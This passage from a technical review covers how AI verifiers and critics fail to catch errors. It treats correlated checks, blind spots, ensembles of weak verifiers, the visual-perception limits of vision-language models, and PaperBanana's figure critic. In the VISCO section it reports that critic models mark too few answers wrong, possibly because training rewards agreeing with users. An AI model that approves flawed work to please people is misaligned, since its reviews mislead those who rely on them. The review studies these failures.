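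A second model may also help simply because it is better at checking. *PROVE* (2026), another study of medical images, tested a method for detecting wrong answers. The method's AUROC was 0.821 when a different model did the checking and 0.726 when models checked their own answers. But the outside checker was GPT-5.4, which scored 0.801 even on its own answers, while the other models scored about 0.64 on theirs. Much of the improvement could therefore come from using a stronger checker.

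### Why do stronger generators make errors that are harder to catch?

A verifier that works well with one generator may fail with a better one. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's answers. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. The comparison used problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, so differences in problem difficulty alone don't explain the gap. Qwen3 and this verifier are from the same developer, which may have widened the gap, but nearly all the verifiers showed the same trend.

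The reason seems to be that weak and strong generators make different kinds of errors. Weak generators often contradict themselves, which a verifier can spot without solving the problem. Strong generators more often make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. Zhou and colleagues had another model classify the errors and found that obvious ones became rarer as the generators improved.

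Verification can help a weaker generator nearly catch up with a stronger one. On 181 fairly easy problems, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 points less accurate than Gemma2-27B. After GPT-4o had filtered both models' answers, the gap was 2.5 points. But for the strongest generators, even GPT-4o added little, and it was hardly more useful than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) measured the same effect within one family of generators. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier on school mathematics, the false acceptance rate rose from 12% for answers from a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to 55% for answers from one with 14 billion. In a related experiment, the error rate calculated from the verifier's verdicts stayed near 3%, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. A system that uses the same verifier to filter errors and to measure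 them can't count the errors that the verifier misses.

A better verifier accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected some right ones. On hard mathematics problems, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4.1 cut the share of wrong answers accepted from 42% to about 5%. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers, although only 39% were wrong. Together, these rates imply that it rejected about 15% of the right answers.

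### The mathematics of repeated checks

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, gives a theory of what happens when an answer must pass several related checks. Let p be the share of the generator's answers that are right, and suppose for now that right answers always pass. Let a be the chance that a check accepts a given wrong answer. This chance varies by answer and might be 0.1 for an obvious slip and 0.5 for a missing case in a proof.

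If each check of a particular answer is a new draw with the same chance a, a wrong answer passes k checks with probability a^k. The average of this over all wrong answers is written E[a^k]. Out of all the generator's answers, a share p is right and passes, and a share (1 − p) × E[a^k] is wrong and passes. The reliability of the answers that pass every check is therefore

Reliability after k checks = p / (p + (1 − p) × E[a^k])

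Checks tend to miss the same errors when some wrong answers are harder to catch than others, and an average acceptance rate hides this. Suppose a, the chance that a check accepts a given wrong answer, is 0.1 for half of the wrong answers and 0.5 for the other half. One check accepts 30% of them overall. If a were 0.3 for every wrong answer, five checks would all accept 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. With the two groups, they accept (0.1⁵ + 0.5⁵) / 2, or about 1.6%, which is more than six times as many. Nearly all the survivors come from the group that is harder to catch, so the errors left for each later check are harder to catch on average.

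In Han's main example, half of the answers are right. The value of a averages 0.3, but it varies enough that two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. The table shows the percentage of accepted answers that are right.

| Checks | If independent | If correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9 | 76.9 |
| 2 | 91.7 | 86.7 |
| 3 | 97.4 | 91.3 |
| 5 | 99.8 | 95.3 |
| 10 | 99.9994 | 98.2 |

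Of every 1,000 wrong answers, 47 would pass all five checks. The first check accepts 30% of the wrong answers, but the second accepts 51% of those that remain and the fifth accepts 74%. Someone who measured a single check and assumed the checks were independent would expect only about 2 to pass all five.

### Errors that no check catches

In that example, reliability still approaches 100%, only slowly. This changes if some errors fall in a blind spot, where a = 1. Let s be the share of wrong answers in the blind spot. Each of them passes every check, so they always contribute s to the average. For all other wrong answers a is below 1, so a^k shrinks towards zero as the number of checks grows. E[a^k] therefore approaches s, and reliability approaches a ceiling:

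Ceiling = p / (p + (1 − p) × s)

With p = 0.5 and s = 0.2, the ceiling is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 83%. Out of 100 answers, 50 are right and 50 are wrong, and 10 of the wrong ones are in the blind spot. More checks never remove those 10, so at best 50 of the 60 remaining answers are right. Most of the benefit comes from the first few checks. If each check accepts 30% of the errors outside the blind spot, reliability reaches 82% after three checks.

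A better generator raises the accuracy ceiling if the checker still misses the same share of errors. With p = 0.9 and s = 0.2, the ceiling is about 98%. But Zhou's results suggest that a better generator's errors are harder to catch, and if s rises to 0.5, the ceiling falls to about 95%. Reducing s requires a check that fails on different errors, such as a less similar model, a program or a proof checker.

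Measuring s is hard. Han compared two simulated cases, one in which the verifier always accepted 10% of the wrong answers and one in which it accepted the same 10% with a probability of 97%. The ceilings are 91% and 100%, respectively, but the two cases looked nearly identical with five verdicts per answer. Han could tell them apart only with 50 verdicts per answer. Two verdicts on each wrong answer are enough to estimate the correlation.

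### When do more checks do harm?

Real verifiers also reject right answers. If b is the chance that a check accepts a given right answer, the formula becomes

Reliability after k checks = p × E[b^k] / (p × E[b^k] + (1 − p) × E[a^k])

Han keeps the same wrong answers and adds right answers whose b averages 0.67. A single check looks useful because it accepts right answers more than twice as often as wrong ones.

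| Checks | Reliability if independent (%) | Reliability if correlated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0 | 69.0 |
| 2 | 83.2 | 75.1 |
| 3 | 91.7 | 77.6 |
| 5 | 98.2 | 78.7 |
| 10 | 99.97 | 75.1 |
| 20 | almost 100 | 62.3 |

Reliability peaks at five checks and then falls with each further check. After five checks, most of the remaining wrong answers are ones the verifier nearly always accepts, while few right answers are accepted that consistently. The sixth check accepts 77.7% of the remaining wrong answers and 76.5% of the remaining right ones, so it slightly lowers reliability. The checks also reject most of the right answers; only 18% pass all five, and about 1% pass twenty.

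If the verifier rejects right answers more often, the answer that eventually passes is more likely to be wrong. Han suggests that these rejections add time but don't reduce reliability if the generator tries again after each one. That doesn't follow from the formula, which applies to whichever answer passes.

Han's experiments use only synthetic data. They show that the method can recover correlations that Han put into the simulation, but not how large the correlations are for real generators and verifiers. The theory also assumes that each answer has the same a for every check. That suits repeated calls to one model or to closely related models, but verifiers from different families would need separate values. The theory covers only accepting and rejecting answers. A loop that revises rejected answers can repair some of them, but it also risks introducing new errors.

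### What does a second reviewer find?

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested a second reviewer on the 30 texts from the earlier study of new sessions. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the texts, which contained 150 planted errors. In one review each, Claude found 56 of the errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, and both found 35 of the same ones. Together they found 85 (56.7%), compared with 64 (42.7%) for two reviews by Claude.

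The models' mistakes differed enough for the second review to help, but they weren't independent. With these success rates, two independent reviewers would both have found about 24 of the same errors, and about 96 errors in total. GPT-5.4 may also have helped mainly because it was the better reviewer. On the 29 texts for which all the reviews worked, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors, while one review by each model found 82. That difference could be due to chance.

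The scoring may have put Claude at a disadvantage. A program compared the words in each review with Korean descriptions of the errors, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main comparison were in English.

A weaker second model was less useful than Claude in a new session. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an F1 of 27.0%, or 24.0% when it also saw the original request, compared with Claude's 28.6%. Claude scored highest on code, but all three outside models beat it on tutorials.

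More reviewers also produce more false alarms. Over 70% of GPT-5.4's findings matched none of the planted errors, although some may have been real errors that nobody had planted. About 9% of the outside models' unmatched findings seemed to come from gaps in those models' knowledge, and most of these were claims that a feature or tool did not exist. An editor that acts on such a claim may remove something correct.

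### Combining many weak verifiers

The evidence for using several models is stronger when a system has many answers to choose from. On all seven tests in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), selecting answers by agreement among models from different families worked better than having a single model check its own candidates. In one set-up, this method also beat a majority vote among the generator's own answers by 2.6 points on GPQA, a science test, and by 8.3 points on olympiad problems.

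Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, built a larger system called Weaver. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question, and 33 open models of up to 72 billion parameters scored them. Some were language models prompted to judge answers, and others were reward models, which are trained to score them. The table shows the percentage of questions for which each method selected a correct answer.

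| Method | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 78.0 | 42.9 | 82.6 | 69.9 | 68.4 |
| Majority vote | 83.0 | 47.4 | 84.1 | 74.4 | 72.2 |
| Simple average of ten reward models | 75.4 | 41.3 | 88.1 | 71.4 | 69.1 |
| Weaver | 93.4 | 72.1 | 94.9 | 90.2 | 87.7 |
| Oracle | 98.6 | 81.0 | 96.0 | 92.0 | 91.9 |

Simply averaging the verifiers' scores barely helped, because it gave poor verifiers as much weight as good ones. Weaver converts the scores into votes to accept or reject, discards the least useful verifiers, and gives more weight to those it estimates are more accurate. It needs known answers for only about 1% of the questions, often five to ten, because it estimates accuracy mainly from how often the verifiers agree with one another. By contrast, a baseline that relied on self-verification scored within a point of the first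 answer on every test.

These gains are consistent with Han's theory. Weaver only has to rank a right answer above the wrong ones. It doesn't require every verifier to accept an answer, so one mistaken rejection can't eliminate a right one. The 100 attempts included at least one right answer for 91.9% of the questions. Weaver can't help with the other 8.1%, and a loop with a single draft has no alternatives to rank.

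Weaver's method also assumes that the verifiers' votes are independent given whether the answer is right. If several verifiers share a blind spot, their agreement makes them look more accurate than they are. Weaver still worked well on these tests, but each additional verifier helped less, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute to shared biases on hard questions.

The main drawback is the amount of computation. Weaver used about 35 exaFLOPs per question (an exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations). The researchers then trained a model with 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver's combined scores. This kept about 98% of the accuracy and reduced the computation to about 1 exaFLOP per question, probably nearly all of it for generating the 100 answers. The small model is specific to the kind of question it was trained on, so a new task would require running all the verifiers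 again to produce training data.

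## How well can current models see small visual details?

Adding more verifiers doesn't help if none of them can see the error. A reversed arrow may differ from a correct one by only a few pixels, and a vision-language model can lose those pixels before it starts to reason about the diagram.

### How a picture reaches a language model

A language model works on tokens, so a picture has to become tokens too. Most current designs do this in four steps:

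1. Software shrinks the picture if it exceeds a size limit.
2. The software cuts it into small square patches, often 14 or 16 pixels wide.
3. A neural network called a vision encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers. It also passes information between patches, so each list partly reflects the surroundings.
4. A smaller network converts these lists into the format the language model uses for words, often merging neighbouring patches to save computation. The language model reads the resulting visual tokens together with the question.

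Suppose the order-flow diagram is 3,072 pixels on each side and the limit is 1,024. Shrinking it to fit makes a 2-pixel line thinner than one pixel and a 12-pixel arrowhead 4 pixels wide. The smaller image divides into 64 × 64 = 4,096 patches, each 16 pixels wide, and merging them in groups of four leaves 1,024 tokens. Each token covers 32 × 32 pixels, and the arrowhead takes up less than 2% of that area.

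The arrow's direction can be lost at several points. Shrinking can blur the arrowhead beyond recovery. If it survives, the encoder may record that the patch contains an arrow but not which way it points. If the encoder does record the direction, the language model may not use it. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Reasoning?*, write the picture's contribution to a generated token t as

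h(t) = Σ a(t, j) × v(j), summed over all visual tokens j

Here v(j) is the information in visual token j, and a(t, j) is the attention, or weight, that the model gives it. If the model gives the arrowhead's token almost no weight, the arrowhead's direction has almost no effect on the answer.

Finally, a model's expectations can override what the picture shows. This is probably why the ten models read software diagrams much less accurately when researchers had reversed the arrows.

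*LOCUS* (2026) provides evidence that models don't always use the detail they receive. It trained models to locate the part of an image that matters for a question, rewarding them for overlap with the correct region. The models then did better on fine-detail tasks. More pixels can't explain the gain, because at test time the models still received only the full image, with no enlarged crops.

### From simple shapes to BabyVision

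*Vision language models are blind* (2024) showed that leading models struggled with tasks such as counting how many times two lines cross or telling whether two circles overlap. Later tests use harder versions of such tasks. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 388 questions that need little language or knowledge, such as following a line through a tangle or finding two identical patterns. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%, while the best model at the time, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%. The table shows accuracy in per cent on some of the tasks closest to checking a diagram.

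| Task | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines observation | 100 | 83.3 | 55.6 | 0 |
| Metro map | 91.7 | 58.3 | 41.7 | 5.6 |
| Maze | 95.0 | 30.0 | 15.0 | 8.3 |
| Connect the lines | 89.5 | 13.2 | 31.6 | 8.8 |
| Count the same patterns | 92.7 | 61.4 | 25.7 | 6.7 |
| Find the same | 80.0 | 14.7 | 8.8 | 5.9 |

Gemini failed a task that required following three tangled lines from pieces of rubbish to coloured bins. It switched lines at a crossing and so swapped two of the endpoints. Chen and colleagues suggest that models turn a continuous curve into a series of verbal directions, such as "goes left, then down", and have to guess which branch to take at each crossing. This explanation fits the examples, but the team didn't test it by changing how a model represents the line.

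Models still did poorly when asked to draw the answer instead of describing it. On a version of the test for image generators, the best model, NanoBanana-Pro, scored 18.3% overall and 0% on both mazes and connecting lines.

Newer models score much higher when they can run code. In July 2026, Kimi (2026), which developed Kimi K3, reported that models using Python scored 90.5% (Claude Fable 5), 88.9% (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 85.7% (Kimi K3) on BabyVision. With code, a model can enlarge part of an image, measure distances or follow pixels of one colour. The scores don't separate gains due to better vision from gains due to these tools. Kimi also tested the same models with and without Python on ZeroBench, a set of very hard visual puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. Python raised Claude Fable 5's score from 23% to 46% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 17% to 35%.

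### What remains difficult in late 2026

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, November 2026), the most recent broad test, collects questions meant to be easy for people but hard for models. Each question had to be clear, have only one right answer, depend on the image alone and be impossible to answer from the text. Three adults, working independently, also had to answer it correctly within 60 seconds. The researchers then removed the questions that were too easy for models, which left 2,876.

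Eight models had three attempts at each question, and a question counted as solved if at least one attempt was correct. The table shows the percentage of questions solved by the three best models and by GPT-5.6 Sol, which came sixth.

| Ability (number of questions) | GPT-6 Astra | Qwen-3.8-Max | Seed-Evolving | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (2,876) | 65.6 | 63.9 | 58.4 | 37.2 |
| Counting (131) | 27.5 | 22.9 | 26.0 | 10.7 |
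| Reading text content (137) | 45.3 | 42.3 | 35.8 | 16.8 |
| Recognising contours (61) | 68.9 | 54.1 | 49.2 | 24.6 |
| Tracing lines (25) | 84.0 | 80.0 | 68.0 | 28.0 |
| Reading charts (475) | 78.7 | 67.4 | 66.1 | 55.8 |
| Recognising shapes (247) | 89.9 | 84.2 | 79.8 | 61.9 |

Line tracing seems to have improved a great deal. GPT-6 Astra solved 21 of 25 questions, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 7. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 65% to 94% for Astra and 14% to 48% for Sol, so the difference is unlikely to be chance, but the exact scores are uncertain because there were so few questions.

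A critic in a self-correction loop would probably do worse than these figures suggest, because it often gets only one attempt, and if it gets three, nobody tells it which answer was right. A model that solves 84% of the questions in at least one of three attempts could be right in anywhere from 28% of its individual attempts, if it solves each of those questions only once, to 84%, if it solves them every time.

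Other features of the test make the models look worse than they would in ordinary use. The researchers removed the easy questions, so a score of 27.5% on counting doesn't mean that GPT-6 Astra miscounts three-quarters of everyday scenes. The reviewers could also zoom in on the original images, while three of the eight models received resized ones. Some of the counting may not be easy for people. One question asks how many rings have exactly the same colour as a marked ring. The answer is 106, so a reviewer would have to find and count almost two matching rings per second to finish in 60 seconds.

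The models' answers to the ring-counting question ranged from 16 to 171. GPT-6 Astra answered 56, 78 and 121 in its three attempts. The displayed reasoning often listed coordinates for the rings, which made the counting look precise but did not produce a correct total.

In another example, models replaced a misspelled word with the one expected in context. Su and colleagues asked four models to copy the text from a jagged speech bubble, the kind comics use for shouting. The text was "cirto", but all four models read it as "grito", the Spanish word for a shout, in all three attempts. A proofreader would want to catch this kind of error, and a majority vote among the models would have missed it. Su and colleagues chose this example from questions that all four models had failed, so it doesn't show how often such substitutions happen.

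### Why models rank differently on different tests

GPT-5.6 Sol did poorly on HumanSightBench but scored 59.7% overall on PerceptionBench, the highest of the sixteen models tested. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2026) built *PerceptionBench* by examining models' wrong answers on 42 existing benchmarks and finding where each answer first went wrong. They derived ten basic abilities from the visual errors, then wrote 3,000 questions that each test one ability.

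*Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026) reproduces the leaderboard with scores for each ability. Among the top eight models, GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest on counting (62.4%) and locating objects (76.7%). However, it scored lowest of the eight on hallucination (26.9%), the ability on which models did worst on average. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 50.6% on hallucination, although its overall score was almost 8 points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

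GPT-5.6 Sol scored 62.4% on one counting test but only 10.7% on the other, even with three attempts, which is hard to explain if both tests measure the same ability. The difference may come from how Su and colleagues used models to remove easy questions. They don't name those models, but if GPT-5.6 Sol or a closely related model was among them, the test would contain an unusually large share of the questions that GPT-5.6 Sol gets wrong. Its 28% on line tracing also can't be a general rate for reading arrows, because it correctly listed most of the directed connections in the earlier test with synthetic diagrams.

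An overall vision score is therefore a weak guide for choosing a critic. A small test using the kind of figure the loop will produce, with known errors in it, would be more informative.

### Failing to see or failing to reason

A model can answer a question about a picture wrongly because it misread the picture or because it reasoned badly from a correct reading. Yang and colleagues separate these causes by taking the questions a model got wrong and improving one ability at a time.

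To improve perception, a stronger model describes each picture in detail without seeing the question, and the original model tries again with that description. The share of its errors that the original model now corrects is its perceptual headroom. To improve reasoning, the original model writes the description and the stronger model answers from it. The share of the original model's errors that the stronger model corrects is the reasoning headroom, provided the stronger model can also answer from the picture itself.

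Suppose a model makes 100 errors. If better descriptions fix 40 of them, a stronger reasoner fixes 30, and 15 errors are in both groups, then perceptual headroom is 40% and reasoning headroom is 30%. The 45 errors that neither change fixes remain unexplained.

The researchers measured this for four models on 17 benchmarks. As expected, PerceptionBench had more perceptual headroom, and MMMU, a test of college-level knowledge, generally had more reasoning headroom. All four models had more to gain from better perception on MathVista, even though it is supposed to test mathematical reasoning. On MME, the main limit was reasoning for two Qwen models and perception for Gemma 3. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers, brought smaller gains where perceptual headroom was larger, so better reasoning doesn't necessarily improve perception.

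The method is biased towards attributing errors to perception. Two stronger models each write a description, and the original model tries each one with and without the picture, so it has four chances to correct an error. The reasoning test gives it only two, one for each stronger model. Some of the extra corrections may be luck. But the method may also miss perception failures when the errors are fine-grained, because a description written without knowing the question may leave out small details, such as the direction of each arrow in a flow diagram.

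*Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) separates errors of perception from errors of factual knowledge. Asked which country a pictured palace was in, one model answered Beijing. The picture showed Mukden Palace in Shenyang, and a follow-up question showed that the model had mistaken it for the Forbidden City. Another model correctly recognised a moth but gave the wrong native region for it.

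The researchers turned such follow-ups into a fixed sequence of tests. A model counts as recognising the subject if it answers yes to the right name and no to three wrong ones. If it recognises the subject but answers the question wrongly, the researchers ask again and include the name. A right answer then means the model has stored the fact but couldn't retrieve it from the picture. Another wrong answer suggests it lacks the fact. The researchers also blurred and degraded pictures until the model stopped recognising the subject, to create examples in which the image caused the error.

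All the types of failure occurred in four open models. The researchers then trained small classifiers to predict the type from a model's internal activations before it answered. Matching the help to the predicted failure, for example by repairing the image or supplying the missing fact, raised accuracy by 31 to 39 points. Much of that gain is unsurprising, since some of the help was the missing information itself. Failures on blurred images may also differ from failures to see a sharp but tiny arrowhead.

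The same approach works for a critic that misses the reversed arrow in a picture. If it finds the error when given an accurate written list of the connections, the problem is in reading the picture. Otherwise, the problem is in its reasoning.

### Criticising an answer about a picture

Another problem for critics is that the text they are checking can influence what they see in an image. In *VISCO*, Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested 24 vision-language models as critics of step-by-step answers about pictures. The 1,645 answers came from seven models and covered mathematics, science, spatial relations, reading text and other tasks. Of these, 502 had a wrong final answer and another 179 reached the right answer through faulty steps. Three trained annotators marked every step as right or wrong and explained each error.

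Wu and colleagues gave each model three F1 scores, for judging final answers, judging steps and explaining errors, and combined them using the geometric mean. A model that guesses which steps are wrong but can't explain why therefore gets a low combined score. People scored 86.5 on a sample of the test.

The researchers then asked each model to revise the answers, using either the human critiques or its own. They measured the correction gain, the percentage of wrong answers corrected minus the percentage of right answers made wrong, or CS − (1 − CL) in the notation for repeated revision. A loop with a positive gain can still lower accuracy if most answers were right to begin with.

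| Model | Critique score | Gain with human critiques | Gain with its own critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.4 | 76.2 | 28.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.3 | 73.7 | 25.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.0 | 78.0 | 24.9 |
| LLaVA-Critic 72B | 42.6 | 58.9 | 15.4 |
| LLaVA-OV 72B | 35.3 | 33.4 | −10.2 |
| InternVL2 76B | 26.4 | 72.7 | 11.7 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 11.4 | 34.8 | −11.7 |

InternVL2 76B wrote poor critiques but revised its answers well when given good ones, while LLaVA-OV 72B wrote better critiques but benefited less from good ones. For the three top proprietary models, replacing their critiques with human ones roughly tripled the gain from revision. However, the human critiques reveal which answers are wrong, and explaining a misread number may also reveal the correct one.

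Human critiques led to better revisions when they gave a verdict and explanation for each step. The same detail in model critiques didn't reliably help and sometimes did harm, since a critic that must explain every step has more chances to be wrong. Training improved the critics. LLaVA-Critic, trained to evaluate answers, was the best open model in the test.

### Three ways the critics failed

The models were worse at checking what an answer claimed about the picture than at checking its reasoning. GPT-4o scored 46.8 on perception tasks and 55.7 on reasoning tasks, while people scored slightly higher on perception (88.5 against 84.6). Wu and colleagues examined 100 faulty critiques by hand and found that misreading the picture alone caused 38% of the errors on reasoning tasks, and misreading combined with faulty reasoning caused another 22%.

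The second problem was that every model marked fewer answers or steps as wrong than the annotators did. LLaVA-1.6-34B marked only 5.7% as wrong. Wu and colleagues suggest that training encourages models to agree with users. In a self-correction loop, this leads models to accept wrong answers or steps.

The third problem was that once a model had found an error, it tended to reject all the later steps too. In one answer, the critic rejected the faulty fourth step and also the fifth, even though the fifth relied on the third step and not the fourth. The researchers confirmed this tendency by planting an error in the middle of otherwise correct reasoning. The models then flagged many more of the correct steps, especially those after the error. An editor that follows such a critique may change steps that were right.

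### Looking back at the picture

Wu and colleagues' remedy, LookBack, makes the critic check the picture before giving a verdict. It extracts the individual claims about the picture from each step of an answer and turns them into questions. For example, the claim that a toilet is behind a cat becomes "Is the toilet directly behind the cat?" The model answers each question from the picture, along with the original question, and uses these answers to write its critique.

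| Model | Critique score before | With LookBack | Correction gain before | With LookBack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 8B | 23.3 | 30.7 | 5.5 | 11.7 |
| InternVL2 26B | 25.2 | 38.7 | 6.0 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.0 | 55.5 | 24.9 | 36.4 |
| GPT-4o | 52.2 | 57.7 | 28.8 | 34.9 |

Critique scores rose by an average of about 13 points on perception tasks and 7 on reasoning tasks. The models also rejected more often. InternVL2 26B judged 11.1% of its inputs wrong without LookBack and 31.4% with it, close to the 30.5% of final answers that were wrong.

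Even so, GPT-4o's correction gain with LookBack was less than half its gain with human critiques. The critic can still misread the picture when answering the right question. LookBack's questions also come from the claims under review, so nothing prompts the critic to look for something the answer left out, such as a missing arrow. A yes-or-no question may also suggest its own answer, so "Which box does this arrow enter?" is safer than "Does this arrow enter the payment box?" All these models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

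### Finding the evidence before judging it

LookBack has the critic re-examine the whole picture, where the relevant detail may be tiny. *LOCI* (Bousselham, Caron and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two copies of the same model, a locator and a critic. The locator writes code to crop and enlarge the parts of the picture it selects as relevant. The critic receives the question, the picture and these crops, but not the locator's explanation, and decides whether the crops contain enough evidence for an answer. If not, it describes what is missing and the locator searches again, for up to ten rounds.

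The main test was V*, a set of 191 questions about complex scenes. The researchers also gave Gemini 2.5 Pro oracle crops, which showed exactly the relevant objects. The table shows its accuracy and the average number of tokens it used per question.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 83.8 | 330 |
| Self-Refine, no cropping | 81.5 | 4,188 |
| Self-Refine with cropping | 85.2 | 4,201 |
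| One model locates, verifies and answers | 85.9 | 4,117 |
| Best of ten answers, with cropping | 89.0 | 36,310 |
| Locator without a critic | 89.2 | 9,500 |
| Majority vote of ten, with cropping | 89.7 | 4,281 |
| LOCI | 92.7 | 3,690 |
| Oracle crops | 98.2 | – |

Rechecking in words alone did slightly worse than answering once, although it used more than ten times as many tokens. The oracle crops removed almost nine in ten errors, and the questions Gemini still got wrong were ambiguous. So on this test, Gemini could usually read a detail once it had a close view.

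Hiding the locator's explanation from the critic also seems to matter. When the critic could read it, accuracy fell from 92.7% to 87.2%, because the critic tended to accept crops of the wrong thing after reading a convincing account of them. This agrees with evidence from text that models judge their own work better in a new conversation. However, the 5.5-point drop is about ten questions, and LOCI's lead over a majority vote is only about six questions. Gemini's gains over a direct answer were smaller on two other tests of detailed images (4.3 and 4.8 points). Qwen3-VL gained between 5.8 and 12.1 points across the three tests.

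Bousselham and colleagues conclude that the main limit is finding the right place to look. Their oracle experiment supports this, but a crop tells the model where to look and can also spread a small object over many more visual tokens. In the example at the start, an enlarged crop could make the 4-pixel arrowhead 12 pixels wide again, or wider, because the code can take the crop from the original file. Researchers could separate the two effects by marking the right place on the full image without enlarging it.

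How much crops help also depends on the kind of question. V* questions are mostly about particular objects, and one or two good crops can show everything relevant. To count 106 matching rings, the model needs a reliable record of which ones it has already counted, and enlarging the rings doesn't provide that record. Similarly, when the model follows a line, one crop can show an arrowhead entering the payment box and another can show a line leaving the packing box, but the model still has to work out whether they belong to the same arrow.

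## Why do wrong arrows and connections survive review in AI-drawn figures?

Wrong connections are the main fault in figures from *PaperBanana*, a system for illustrating scientific papers that researchers at Google and Peking University released in January 2026. A critic reviews each figure over three rounds, but the developers found that it often misses these errors. They suspect it can't see them, which would fit the visual limits of current models. Errors may also remain because the image model can't carry out a correction, redrawing adds new errors, or the critic approves figures too easily.

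### How PaperBanana draws and reviews a figure

A user supplies the text that describes a method and a caption that sets the scope of the figure. Five agents then work in turn:

1. The Retriever picks ten similar figures from a collection of 292.
2. The Planner uses these examples to write a detailed description of the new figure.
3. The Stylist rewrites the description to follow a style guide, which it compiled from the whole collection.
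4. The Visualizer, an image model, draws the figure from the description.
5. The Critic compares the drawing with the method text and caption, then rewrites the description to correct any problems.

The Visualizer draws the figure again from the new description, and the last two steps repeat for three rounds. Gemini-3-Pro does the reading and writing, and Nano-Banana-Pro does the drawing.

The Visualizer receives only the new description, not the previous drawing, which limits what the Critic can correct. Suppose the description of the order-flow diagram correctly has an arrow from "check the payment" to "pack the goods", but the drawing shows it backwards. The description has no mistake to fix. The Critic can state the direction more firmly, but the image model still has to draw that arrow and the 19 others correctly.

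### What the Critic adds

The developers tested PaperBanana on 292 diagrams from papers at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference. A judge model compared each generated figure with the published one. A win scores 100, a tie 50 and a loss 0. Faithfulness measures agreement with the method text and caption. The overall score depends first on faithfulness and readability, and conciseness and aesthetics break ties.

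| Version | Faithfulness | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Image model alone | 43.0 | 43.2 |
| Planner and Visualizer | 41.9 | 44.2 |
| Retriever, Planner and Visualizer | 39.2 | 49.2 |
| The same, with the Stylist | 30.7 | 45.6 |
| With the Stylist and one round of criticism | 38.3 | 51.8 |
| With the Stylist and three rounds of criticism | 45.8 | 60.2 |
| Human figures | 50.0 | 50.0 |

Human-drawn figures score 50 by definition, because a figure compared with itself is a tie. A faithfulness score of 45.8 therefore doesn't mean that 45.8% of the figures were correct.

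The Stylist sometimes removed technical details when it polished the description, which cut faithfulness from 39.2 to 30.7. Three rounds of criticism then raised it by 15.1 points to 45.8, but more than half of that gain only reversed the Stylist's damage. The full system scores 6.6 points higher on faithfulness than the version with neither Stylist nor Critic, and only 2.8 points higher than the image model alone.

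The table has no version with the Critic but without the Stylist, so it doesn't show how many drawing errors the Critic corrects. Missing details are also easier to find than wrong arrows, because the Critic can notice an omission by comparing the method text with the description, without tracing any lines in the drawing.

In a preliminary failure analysis, illustrated with three figures, the developers describe redundant connections and lines that join the wrong boxes. They mention reversed arrows elsewhere. *SciFig* (2026), which describes another system for drawing scientific figures, reports that its feedback rounds fixed overlapping elements, poor alignment and badly routed arrows, but were less reliable on the content of individual components. One finished figure lacked a node in a graph, and another contained a wrong formula. A reviewer can see at a glance that an arrow cuts through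 a box, but has to compare the figure with the text to notice a missing node or a reversed arrow.

### A judge with the same blind spots

PaperBanana used Gemini-3-Pro as both the critic and the judge of its figures, so the judge may miss the same wrong arrows as the critic. Faithfulness scores could then rise even if the number of wrong arrows stays the same.

To check the judge, two people scored 50 figures and settled their disagreements by discussion. *PaperBanana* reports the agreement as Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two sets of scores rank the figures identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. On faithfulness, the judge's tau was 0.43 with the human scores and 0.51 with those of Gemini-3-Flash, a model from the same family as the judge. The sample is too small to read much into that difference, but a tau of 0.43 is low enough that the judge could miss many errors that people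 notice. In a separate blind comparison of 50 cases, people preferred PaperBanana's figure 73% of the time and the image model's own figure 7% of the time. The system therefore makes better figures overall, but that comparison also covered readability and style.

Lange and colleagues show how much the choice of judge matters. In testing AutoIllustrate, the Sakana AI tool that builds each panel as an editable file, they scored the same figures with two judges. The table shows the faithfulness scores on PaperBanana's test.

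| Figures from | Judged by GPT-6 Astra | Judged by Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| AutoIllustrate | 32.0 | 43.7 |
| AutoIllustrate without its critics | 25.2 | 42.8 |
| PaperBanana with Gemini models | 18.5 | 36.0 |
| PaperBanana with Claude, GPT-5.5 and GPT Image 2 | 18.2 | 53.1 |

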